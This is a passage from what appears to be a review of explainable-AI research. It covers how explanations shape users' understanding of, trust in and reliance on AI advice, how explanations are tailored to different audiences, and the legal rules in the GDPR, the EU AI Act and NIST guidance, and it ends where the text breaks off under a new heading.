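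Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, emphasise what explanations omit. They argue that people understand an AI system's behaviour much as they understand a person's, and so want to know how the system represented the situation, what led it to that representation, and what else affected the outcome. In their example, a self-driving car does 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone because debris on its camera made it misread the sign. It then hits an unseen bump and crashes into a wall. If the manufacturer reported only the speeding, people might suppose that the software ignores speed limits. Jacovi and colleagues examined a wide range of explanation methods and found that each left out at least one part of such an account, which users may then fill in wrongly.

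They call an explanation successful if the user's understanding of the system is consistent with further observations. Nora's table fails that test, but she could correct her mistake if the bank let her try different inputs. She would enter a higher figure for credit used, see the score fall, and have to give up her assumption. With only the table, she may not discover the mistake until she has run up more debt and applied again.

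Neither bias nor omission is enough to explain these errors alone. The same nine people made different mistakes with different explanations, inferring importance from steepness in one case and from inclusion in the smallest change in another. Each mistake depended on what that explanation left out, which bias does not account for. But the errors persisted when people used the dashboard, which supplied the missing information, so omission cannot be the only cause. The whole-model explanation showed the entire calculation, and people still recognised its limits only about a quarter of the time.

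Bove and colleagues conclude that some failures come from a poor fit between the explanation and the user. Xuan and colleagues take a similar view of leaky explanations. This view suggests that a user who has drawn an unsupported conclusion needs to learn why it does not follow, as well as where to find the right answer. A bank could not attach every possible warning to Nora's table, because the list would be too long to read. The warning she needs depends on what she is trying to find out. If she wants to raise her score, she needs to know that a minus sign does not show whether to raise or lower an input. A developer looking at the same table might instead need a reminder that it describes only one applicant.

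## What explanations do to users' confidence in advice

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what a computer program would have to do before they would accept its advice on patients. The physicians rated 15 possible demands, and the researchers averaged the answers on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain came first. These are some of the ratings:

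| Demand | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

On these ratings, physicians minded occasional errors less than missing reasons, which fits a common argument about opaque advice. Suppose a program recommends the antibiotic gentamicin without giving a reason. The physician cannot tell whether the program accounted for her patient's weak kidneys. If she had a different drug in mind, she will probably keep to her own plan because she has been given no reason to change it. A single mistake could also do lasting damage to her trust. If she could trace it to a mistyped test result, she could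 go on trusting the program with other patients, but without reasons she has to suspect the rest of its advice too. *Knowing (Not) to Know* cites 2015 work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues which suggests that people become reluctant to trust an AI after it makes an error.

The survey is limited evidence for this argument because it recorded what physicians said they wanted and did not require them to accept or reject a program's advice. More than half of the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 61 of the 149 other physicians the researchers approached replied.

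Later experiments give little support to three predictions that follow from the argument. The first is that people rely little on advice that comes without reasons. The second is that explanations raise users' confidence mainly when the advice is right, because they let users spot bad advice. The third is that this extra confidence comes from comprehension, so explanations that raise trust also improve results on comprehension tests.

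### Trust without information

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews research on people who make decisions with an AI's advice. It cites several experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. In a 2019 laboratory study of a nutrition adviser, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones, although 30 participants are too few to show that the two are equally persuasive.

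More information can also reduce trust. In 2016, René Kizilcec varied how much students in an online course learned about the algorithm that turned their classmates' marks into a grade. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading less, unless they had received an explanation of how it worked. Too much detail reduced that benefit. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no difference. The benefit of an explanation for disappointed students is some of the better evidence for the argument about opacity.

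The form of an explanation can also affect trust. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations for a tool that estimates cancer risk. The type and format of the explanations changed people's trust and perceived understanding, much as adding a language model's text to charts raised trust. But comprehension tests showed no difference between the explanations.

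### Two users of the same adviser

The accuracy of users' final decisions can mislead researchers as much as users' trust can. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two people see its answers and decide whether to accept each one. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one.

| | User A | User B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 78 |
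| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 5 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 15 | 2 |
| Final score | 60 + 15 = 75 | 78 + 2 = 80 |
| All answers accepted | 65 | 96 |

User B trusts the AI more and scores higher than User A, but B's decisions did not improve the score. B rejected two wrong answers and two right ones, so B would also have scored 80 by accepting every answer unread. User A caught three quarters of the AI's errors.

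The difference would show if the AI got worse. Let p be the share of its answers that are right, and suppose that both users go on accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates. Their expected scores, as shares of all questions, are then:

- User A: 0.75p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75
- User B: 0.975p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.875p

A and B score the same when p is about 0.74. With a model that is right 73% of the time, like the network behind Nora's card decision, A would score slightly higher. With a model that is right half the time, A would still score 75% and B would fall to about 54%.

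User A's judgement is not ideal either, since 20 of the 35 answers that A rejected were right. Rejecting a yes-or-no answer helps only if it is more likely to be wrong than right, so A would have scored five points more by accepting everything. A can tell good advice from bad to some degree but rejects answers on weak suspicion. An explanation that helped A reject only the most doubtful answers could raise the score above 80, whereas one that only made A more trusting would at best bring A level with B.

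To judge reliance, a researcher therefore needs to know how often people accept right advice, how often they accept wrong advice, and how well the person and the AI would each score alone. But Fok and Weld point out a weakness in the usual definition of appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose an AI gives a loan officer the same advice about two applicants with identical records, and one repays while the other defaults. By that definition, the officer was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing distinguished the applicants at the time.

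Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting advice when the AI is expected to do better than the person. If User B could not have spotted the 18 errors and would have scored only 60 alone, accepting those answers was a sensible strategy.

### Acceptance of wrong answers from a language model

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, counted right and wrong answers separately. They gave high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. They wanted participants who knew enough to follow an explanation but too little to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct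 judgement.

The researchers divided 125 people equally among five groups. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that trace instead. The other two groups saw explanations that a second model had written afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer (one-sided), and the other saw arguments for and against it (two-sided).

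| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

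False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell by about three points with the one-sided explanation. It fell even though people accepted more wrong answers than they did with no explanation, because their acceptance of right answers rose even more.

The group that saw only answers accepted 57% of them, although just half were right. They accepted too much unexplained advice and could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

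Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. People who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, and they made as many correct judgements as the two-sided group. Each condition also had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance alone could move the acceptance rate by ten points either way, which is more than the four-point rise with one-sided explanations or the seven-point fall with two-sided ones.

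Before seeing each answer, participants rated how familiar the problem was. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of correct judgements, followed by the percentage of false trust.

| Familiarity with the problem | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80 / 29 | 64 / 33 | 79 / 21 | 77 / 33 | 62 / 29 |
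| Might solve it with more time | 47 / 51 | 62 / 41 | 52 / 45 | 61 / 37 | 64 / 36 |
| Cannot solve it | 47 / 54 | 59 / 44 | 57 / 48 | 51 / 54 | 57 / 46 |

People who already knew the answer judged best without any explanation, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. The largest gain was among people who might have solved the problem with more time. Their correct judgements rose from 47% to 64% with a two-sided explanation. Among people who could not solve it, the one-sided explanation helped least, and more than half of the answers they accepted were wrong. Some of these groups must have been small, especially in the first row, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the ranking within a row.

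People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 57% for reasoning traces, even though the second model had written the one-sided explanations without taking part in R1's reasoning. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so an unhelpful trace was a useful warning. A system that rewrote every trace to read smoothly might remove that warning.

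### More reliance without better prediction

A counterfactual explanation can state exact values or ranges. For a house, a point counterfactual might read, "With a living area of 95 square metres, the predicted price would have been €50,000 lower." An interval counterfactual might give 90 to 100 square metres instead. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared the two types in a study of 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices. Each person saw point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, SHAP scores or no explanation.

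In the first of the experiment's three stages, people saw the model's prediction for each of 20 houses, along with any explanation their group received, and then estimated the true price. Only the interval group's estimates were significantly closer than those of the group without explanations. In the second stage, people estimated both the true price and the model's prediction for another 20 houses before seeing either, which is a forward simulation test. No group did significantly better than the group without explanations on either estimate.

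For the last 30 houses, people chose between the model's estimate and their own, and their chance of winning a £50 gift card depended on their score. When people could see all ten facts about a house, the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. When the researchers hid three of the facts, every group chose the model most of the time, and the differences between groups disappeared. Even people without explanations were willing to rely on the model when they knew they lacked information.

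Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, although they conclude that interval explanations are clearly better for both understanding and trust. Point counterfactuals also came close to significantly outperforming no explanation in the first stage (p = 0.079). That stage is a doubtful test of understanding because the model's estimates tended to be better than people's own, so anyone who moved closer to its prediction would usually have improved without understanding anything. The second stage tested understanding more directly and showed no benefit. Because the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, they could not show whether the interval group would have noticed a worse model.

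### The feeling of seeing the AI's reasons

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could revise their first judgement after seeing an AI's recommendation. For 102 of them, the recommendation came with a SHAP explanation. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that only half of its recommendations were right.

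Across the 12 cars, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times on average, and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice made their decisions slightly worse overall. To find out why, the researchers asked people how clearly they felt they could see the AI's reasoning (perceived transparency), how competent they thought the AI was, and how responsible they held it for the result. They then estimated how perceived transparency was linked to switches from right to wrong answers.

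| Link between perceived transparency and harmful switches | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

In this model, people who feel they can see the AI's reasons resist bad advice better if their trust and sense of responsibility stay the same. But they also tend to trust the AI more and feel less responsible, and overall they make more harmful switches.

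This result concerns people's feelings more than the explanations. SHAP raised perceived transparency only modestly, and the correlation between receiving an explanation and making harmful switches was 0.105, which is compatible with no effect in a sample of 200. The researchers also measured trust and responsibility after the task, without manipulating either. Some people may have followed the AI for other reasons, then made sense of their choice by rating the AI as competent. The experiment shows that perceived transparency can accompany worse decisions, but it does not establish that the SHAP explanations caused those decisions.

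### Confidence in the advice and confidence in oneself

A loan officer may ignore good advice because she doubts the AI or because she overrates her own judgment. Her recorded decisions look the same either way, but only doubt about the AI supports the claim that opacity undermines confidence in the advice. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments that measured people's confidence both in the AI's advice and in themselves.

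In the first study, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats, and a prediction within 10% of the real price counted as accurate. For each flat, agents chose whether to predict the price themselves or leave it to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction. Before choosing, about half saw three worked examples and graphs of how each feature, such as living space, affected the AI's prices in general.

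| | No explanation | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' confidence in their own accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Agents' actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 43.3 | 29.3 |
| Accuracy that agents expected from the AI | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Flats handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error over all flats | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanation reduced agents' confidence in themselves but caused no statistically significant change in their actual accuracy or in the accuracy they expected from the AI. Even without an explanation, agents expected the AI to be more accurate than themselves, yet they kept most of the flats. Their inflated view of their own skill seems to explain part of that choice, which an observer might otherwise have attributed to the AI's opacity.

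Agents with explanations also made better choices about which flats to keep. Their average error on those flats was €289,856, compared with €477,712 for the other group. The graphs are unlikely to have caused this by teaching agents to price flats, because the explanation did not improve the predictions agents kept for themselves when they had to choose before seeing any details of a flat. The explanation also did not help agents anticipate the AI's prices, so it improved their decisions without measurably improving their comprehension of the AI.

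The second experiment had 200 participants who worked in finance or insurance, and the analysis covered the 152 who paid attention. They predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 online loans. With explanations, their overconfidence fell from 11.8 percentage points to 4.2, while the accuracy they expected from the AI hardly changed (69.7% and 68.8%). They handed 59.1% of the loans to the AI, up from 53.5%, and the share of correct predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

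Confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's approach was unlike their own. The graphs seem to have lowered their confidence by showing them that they had overlooked something. When an explanation matched a person's own reasoning, their confidence barely changed.

Lower confidence is not always an improvement. On loans that most people could judge well, participants' confidence fell from 69.8% to 66.2%, although people in an earlier test had judged such loans correctly about 80% of the time. Confidence fell more on the harder loans, where participants were overconfident, so the overall effect was helpful. A group that was already underconfident might have been harmed.

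The estate agents' trust in the AI rose by 0.93 points on a seven-point questionnaire, although their belief in its accuracy did not change significantly. The increase in trust accounted for about a third of the additional flats they handed over, but not for their better choice of which ones. The explanation helped, but the agents would have done even better by handing over every flat, because the AI's average error was only €113,524.

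### Explanations that a user can check

Explanations often raise users' reliance on an AI without improving their decisions. Fok and Weld argue that this happens because an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They measure success by complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Their clearest example is a maze. An AI says there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but checking one only requires following the line. The person can quickly accept every valid path and spend time only on mazes where the line runs into a wall. This can help even if the AI is less accurate than the person. The same asymmetry occurs in computer science problems such as colouring a graph with three colours so that no neighbours match, where a solution can be very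 hard to find but is quick to check.

Fok and Weld expect that even a partial check, such as a line covering 90% of the path, would save enough work to be useful. But the check must fit the question. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, the path to one exit proves little, because the person needs the shortest path to each. In the original task, an invalid path does not prove that the maze has no solution.

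Feature importance rarely lets users check whether an AI's answer is correct. If an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the highlights may be faithful to its calculation, but the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the critic liked the film. If the AI is wrong for a plausible reason, the explanation makes people more confident in a wrong answer. If it is right for a bad reason, someone who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than whether the user can check the answer, though they make an exception for other purposes, such as debugging a model.

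One analysis classified 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 showed no complementary performance. In the remaining three, people did well but may have done so without the explanation, because showing them only the AI's answer and a confidence score had the same result.

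Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so they could easily have judged an explanation checkable because it had worked. This may make the division look neater than it is. A stronger test would have independent judges rate how checkable the explanations are before the experiment.

Most of the later studies fit the theory, though they test it only partially. People could not work out what a car was worth from SHAP scores, and the scores did not clearly help them reject bad advice. In the house-price study by Röber and colleagues, people could not check a price from a counterfactual either, so the interval group's estimates were probably better because they followed a model that was usually closer than they were. In the exam experiment, people gained most from two-sided explanations when they might have solved the problem with more time,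 and so probably knew enough to check some of the arguments. People who could not solve the problem also gained something, which the theory does not predict unless they could check a few individual steps.

The estate agents' results are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's theory. The agents never saw the AI's predictions before deciding, so they had nothing to verify, yet the explanation improved their decisions by making them doubt themselves. Fok and Weld could fairly reply that their theory covers people who receive a recommendation, not people who delegate a task without seeing the AI's prediction, and that the agents did worse than the AI alone. But a bank that wanted to reduce its staff's errors would still value an explanation that cut their average error by 45%, so verification cannot be the only way explanations are useful.

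Nora's loan officer cannot fully verify the advice, because nobody can look up whether she will repay. The officer can still check parts of the explanation. If the table shows that a recent credit application lost her four points, and the file shows that the application belonged to someone with a similar name, the officer has good reason to reconsider. The −11 for credit used gives no such reason if the 82% is correct.

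Whether users can check advice also depends on what they know. Fok and Weld note that a path drawn through a maze helps only people who know what makes such a path valid. Likewise, a specialist could check MYCIN's pairs of antibiotics from her own knowledge, but a student would have to trust them.

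## Tailoring to groups: roles, expertise and legal recipients

Nora's bank rarely knows how much a reader will understand, but it knows whether the reader is an applicant, a loan officer or one of its own engineers. This group label is the simplest user model. Designers prepare one kind of explanation for each group, and the system shows the one that matches the label. This takes little effort, but it helps only if people with the same label need much the same explanation and can follow it.

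### From a role to an explanation

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) ask designers to answer three questions in order: who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. For the first question, they sort people into four groups and rate how much each group usually knows about its field, such as lending or medicine, and about the technology.

| Group | Knowledge of the field | Technical knowledge | Goal | Suggested content | Suggested format |
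| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers (engineers, researchers) | Low | High | Debug and improve the model | Feature importance, traces of the model's internal workings | Numbers, charts |
| Operators (doctors, bankers) | High | Low | Make decisions with the model's output | Counterfactuals | Charts, text, interactive tools |
| Validators (auditors, compliance officers) | Medium | Medium | Check fairness, robustness and legal compliance | Feature importance, counterfactuals, tests of what the model has learned | Charts, text |
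| Subjects (patients, customers) | Low | Low | Understand or contest a decision | Counterfactuals | Text, interactive tools |

The two kinds of knowledge need separate columns because someone can have a lot of one and little of the other. A single scale from novice to expert would misplace a loan officer, who knows lending but not neural networks, and an engineer, for whom the reverse may be true.

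To decide what to explain, designers compare methods on four points: whether a method is local or global, whether it relates inputs to outputs or examines the model's internal workings, whether it needs access to those workings, and how much computing it takes. LIME and one version of SHAP often run the model hundreds of times for a single explanation, which matters if a doctor is waiting for it.

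Dhar and colleagues consider a hypothetical hospital model that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. A clinician who receives a high-risk alert has little time and must decide about one patient, and the hospital has little money for explanation tools. They therefore choose SHAP scores shown in a ranked bar chart. They concede that physicians may not understand SHAP, but expect the choice of format to solve that problem.

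Changing the format is unlikely to be enough. Nora misread her table because it left out the comparison with the average applicant, and a bar chart of the same numbers would leave it out too. The data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied also misread SHAP charts, despite their training. If a group tends to misread a type of content, the designer has to add what is missing or choose other content.

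The pairings are also less settled than the table suggests. In it, Dhar and colleagues recommend interactive tools for operators and subjects, but elsewhere in the paper they say that such tools appeal most to developers, validators and skilled operators. They offer the pairings as starting points and did not test them on users. Researchers also disagree on how many groups there are. Bello and colleagues found that several earlier lists also include owners, such as executives, who are not among these four groups.

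Dhar and colleagues raise two objections to their own hospital example. Designing for the clinician leaves out the patient, who has the most at stake. "Clinician" also covers both a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor, who may differ in how much time they have and how much they trust the model. One person can also have several roles, as when a developer audits a model.

### Users with cognitive disabilities

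Most lists of audiences describe what people know and want, but not whether they can read, remember or concentrate on an explanation. In *Explainable AI for all* (2024), Tielman, Suárez-Figueroa and colleagues proposed adding people with cognitive disabilities, and the caregivers who help some of them make decisions, to these lists. The paper also covers people with low literacy, who may not have a disability.

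Their classification has five levels of language: technical, simplified technical, standard, plain and easy-to-read. Their example of a plain-language explanation for a credit decision tells the applicant that a co-signer with a credit rating above 750 would make approval more likely. The sentence is short and its grammar is simple, but it helps only a reader who knows what a co-signer and a credit rating are.

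John, an invented user, has an intellectual disability that mainly affects his short-term memory. He uses an app that gives advice on healthy eating. The app writes separate explanations of its privacy settings for John, his family and his doctors. It tells John when something is hard to explain, so that he can ask the others for help, and regularly reminds him what they decided together.

Mary has a reading disability and listens to a museum guide that simplifies difficult terms. The simple version is sometimes slightly wrong, so when the guide detects that risk, it warns her and offers the original. This is a sensible way to handle the conflict between faithfulness and comprehension, because Mary can decide for herself how much accuracy to give up. But the system has to be able to detect its own oversimplifications, and both scenarios describe future systems.

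The evidence on simplified text is mixed. Tielman and colleagues cite two studies in which simplification improved reading comprehension among people with cognitive disabilities. In another study, such readers had difficulty with easy-to-read texts that public authorities had written largely for them. One reason may be that the term "cognitive disability" covers very different people. An explanation that suits someone with Alzheimer's disease may not suit someone with autism, so a designer who knows only that a user has a cognitive disability knows that a standard explanation may fail, but not what to replace it with.

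### The same explanation, read with and without AI training

Role-based designs assume that technical training changes how people read an explanation. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 US students on an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and education level.

Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons for its moves in everyday language, another only announced them ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabelled numbers.

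These numbers were Q-values, which are learned estimates of the future reward from each possible action. All three robots chose the action with the highest Q-value, so the numbers could show which action the robot rated best, but not why. Nobody had told the participants what the numbers were.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and understandability, and explained their choices in writing. Some participants in each group read more into the commentary than it contained.

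| Commentary | Typical reading with AI training | Typical reading without AI training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced moves | Says nothing useful | The robot does what it says, so it is working properly |
| Unlabelled numbers | Evidence of a logical method, and data for finding faults | Too advanced to understand, so the robot must be intelligent |

The AI students found the announced moves easier to understand than the numbers, yet ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to diagnose a fault, though most could not say what the numbers meant. One participant without AI training reasoned, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Across all five qualities, the AI students had about twice the odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher, while those without AI training had about twice the odds of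 ranking the robot that announced its moves higher.

In this experiment, the label helped predict which mistake a person was likely to make, which is useful for tailoring because the two groups need different warnings. Ehsan and colleagues suggest making AI-trained users aware of how little Q-values explain, and showing other users examples of impressive-looking numbers that are gibberish.

The robot that gave reasons did best overall, although among people without AI training its lead over the robot that announced its moves was statistically significant only for friendliness. Its reasons came from a separate language system that produced what a person might have said while making the same moves, so the most popular commentary did not describe the calculation that chose them. If the bank picked explanations by popularity within each group, it could end up giving everyone plausible explanations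 that do not describe how it reached its decisions.

The study measured impressions, not comprehension, so it cannot show which group understood the robots better. Participants also had to rank the robots without ties, even on their ability to do a task that all three performed identically, so some may have reported differences they did not feel. The groups probably differed in other ways too, since one was made up of students at a single university and the other of online workers.

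### Age, personality and a comprehension test

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) measured comprehension, and they doubt that explanations should be personalised by fine-grained traits. They recruited 149 people online, aged 18 to 67, to check a model's labelling of internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most to each label. In one comment, a swear word had a weight of 0.829 towards "toxic" and the next word only 0.030.

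Participants had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as possible. They could change a label, adjust a word's weight or add a word that LIME had missed. Before the task, they completed a ten-question personality test and rated their experience with AI. Afterwards they rated their trust and their understanding, then answered 12 questions, worth up to 15 points, on topics such as what the word weights meant, how the model made predictions and how to use the interface.

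The table shows the estimated change in test score associated with each characteristic. Personality scores run from 1 to 7. The figures for gender and AI experience come from a separate analysis.

| Characteristic | Change in score (out of 15) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten more years of age | −0.55 | 0.005 |
| One more point of openness | −0.47 | 0.026 |
| One more point of conscientiousness | −0.27 | 0.142 |
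| One more point of agreeableness | −0.23 | 0.225 |
| One more point of extraversion | −0.03 | 0.846 |
| One more point of neuroticism | +0.08 | 0.630 |
| Male, compared with female | +0.12 | 0.795 |
| One more point of self-rated AI experience | −0.13 | 0.572 |

Only age and openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas) were related to actual understanding. A 30-year age difference was associated with a difference of about 1.7 points in test scores, and age and personality together accounted for only 11% of the variation. Trust and engagement had no convincing link to participants' characteristics, and perceived understanding had at most a weak link to age. People's ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their test scores (correlation 0.014).

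Even the openness result is doubtful. The short personality test measures openness less reliably than the other traits. More open people also seemed to trust the system less, which Nimmo and colleagues found so odd that they suspect the test was measuring something other than openness.

They conclude that members of the public may be more alike than different as users of explanations. They suspect that researchers study traits partly because recruitment platforms supply the data, earlier papers did the same, and traits offer an easy explanation of why one design worked better than another. Personalisation might also require users to fill in a long questionnaire, which is worthwhile only for a system they use repeatedly, and few explainable systems for the public are used that way. Even from a reliable link with age, a designer could not tell what to change for older users.

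Nimmo and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Takami and colleagues, who found that personality-based explanations of e-learning recommendations were more effective than conventional ones.

### Traits are not knowledge of the task

The main objection to Nimmo and colleagues' study is that it measured people's personal characteristics rather than their knowledge of the task. They chose comment moderation because almost any fluent English speaker can recognise an insult without specialist knowledge. The study was therefore unlikely to show a gap like the one between MYCIN's specialist and its student. In Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, by contrast, the benefit of an explanation varied with how familiar people were with the problem.

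The result for AI experience is also limited, because about 95% of participants rated themselves between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The study therefore provides some evidence about small differences among people with little experience, but almost none about the difference between an applicant and an engineer. Ehsan and colleagues compared people whose AI experience differed much more, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

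Everyone also saw the same kind of explanation, so the experiment did not test personalisation itself. Suppose two groups, P and Q, both average 60% on a test after a standard explanation. P averages 75% with a chart and 50% with text, and Q averages the reverse. A study that used only the standard version would find no difference between the groups, yet giving each group its better format would raise the overall average from 60% to 75%. Conversely, if older people score lower by the same amount with every version, age predicts comprehension but tailoring by age would not improve it.

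To justify tailoring, researchers need to show that different groups do best with different explanations. Neither Nimmo and colleagues nor Ehsan and colleagues tested this by measuring comprehension. Nimmo and colleagues remain open to some tailoring, but they want researchers to work out what large groups such as data scientists, field experts and regulators need before turning to finer differences. Their results are a good reason for the bank not to give Nora a personality test, but they don't show whether it should estimate what she knows about credit.

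### An applicant's right to an intelligible explanation

European law also divides people by role. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means.

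A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the formula, her value on each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the result.

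The judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. They reasoned that the explanation is meant to let people contest a decision effectively, which requires understanding the reasons for it. They also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

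The ruling therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and intelligible. Nora's bank could not satisfy it by printing the network's weights, or by sending a clear letter that gave the wrong reasons. But the judges did not say how to show that an explanation is intelligible, and they did not require a comprehension test. The GDPR requires particular care with information addressed to children, but the provisions the judges relied on do not mention adults with cognitive disabilities.

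This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it may still apply when a loan officer has the final say. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The judges held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

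US lenders have a more specific duty to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Saying that an applicant's score was too low is not enough. A standard reason might be that card balances are too high compared with credit limits. For Nora, that reason would be more useful than "−11" because it makes clear that the balances are too high rather than too low.

### The EU AI Act and the NIST principle

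The EU's AI Act deals with two kinds of recipient in separate articles. Article 13 concerns deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. Companies that supply high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must provide instructions that deployers can understand. The Act generally classes models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a company that sold Nora's bank its model would have to meet these requirements.

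Article 86 lets an affected person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly harms their interests. The explanation should cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so Nora could use this right even if a loan officer had refused her. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

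The two articles now have different starting dates. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Danish Standards explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that one aim was to give companies the technical standards they needed before the requirements took effect.

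Article 86 is not in the sections that the EU postponed, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general date in the amended *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules for classifying those systems. It is therefore unclear how much people can use Article 86 before December 2027.

In the United States, NIST's 2021 principles (IR 8312) are voluntary guidance. Under the "meaningful" principle, users should be able to understand the explanations they receive. NIST recognises that developers and end users may need different explanations, that people within a group differ in prior knowledge, and that experience changes what a person finds meaningful. A loan officer who has read a thousand explanations may need less detail, or different detail, than a new colleague with the same job title.

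## Estimating what an individual user knows

Suppose two loan officers at Nora's bank have the same job title, but only one knows that a feature importance score compares an applicant with the average. To explain well to both why Nora was refused a loan, a system needs to estimate separately what each officer knows. It can ask them, test them, or infer it from what they write and do.

### Evidence of knowledge

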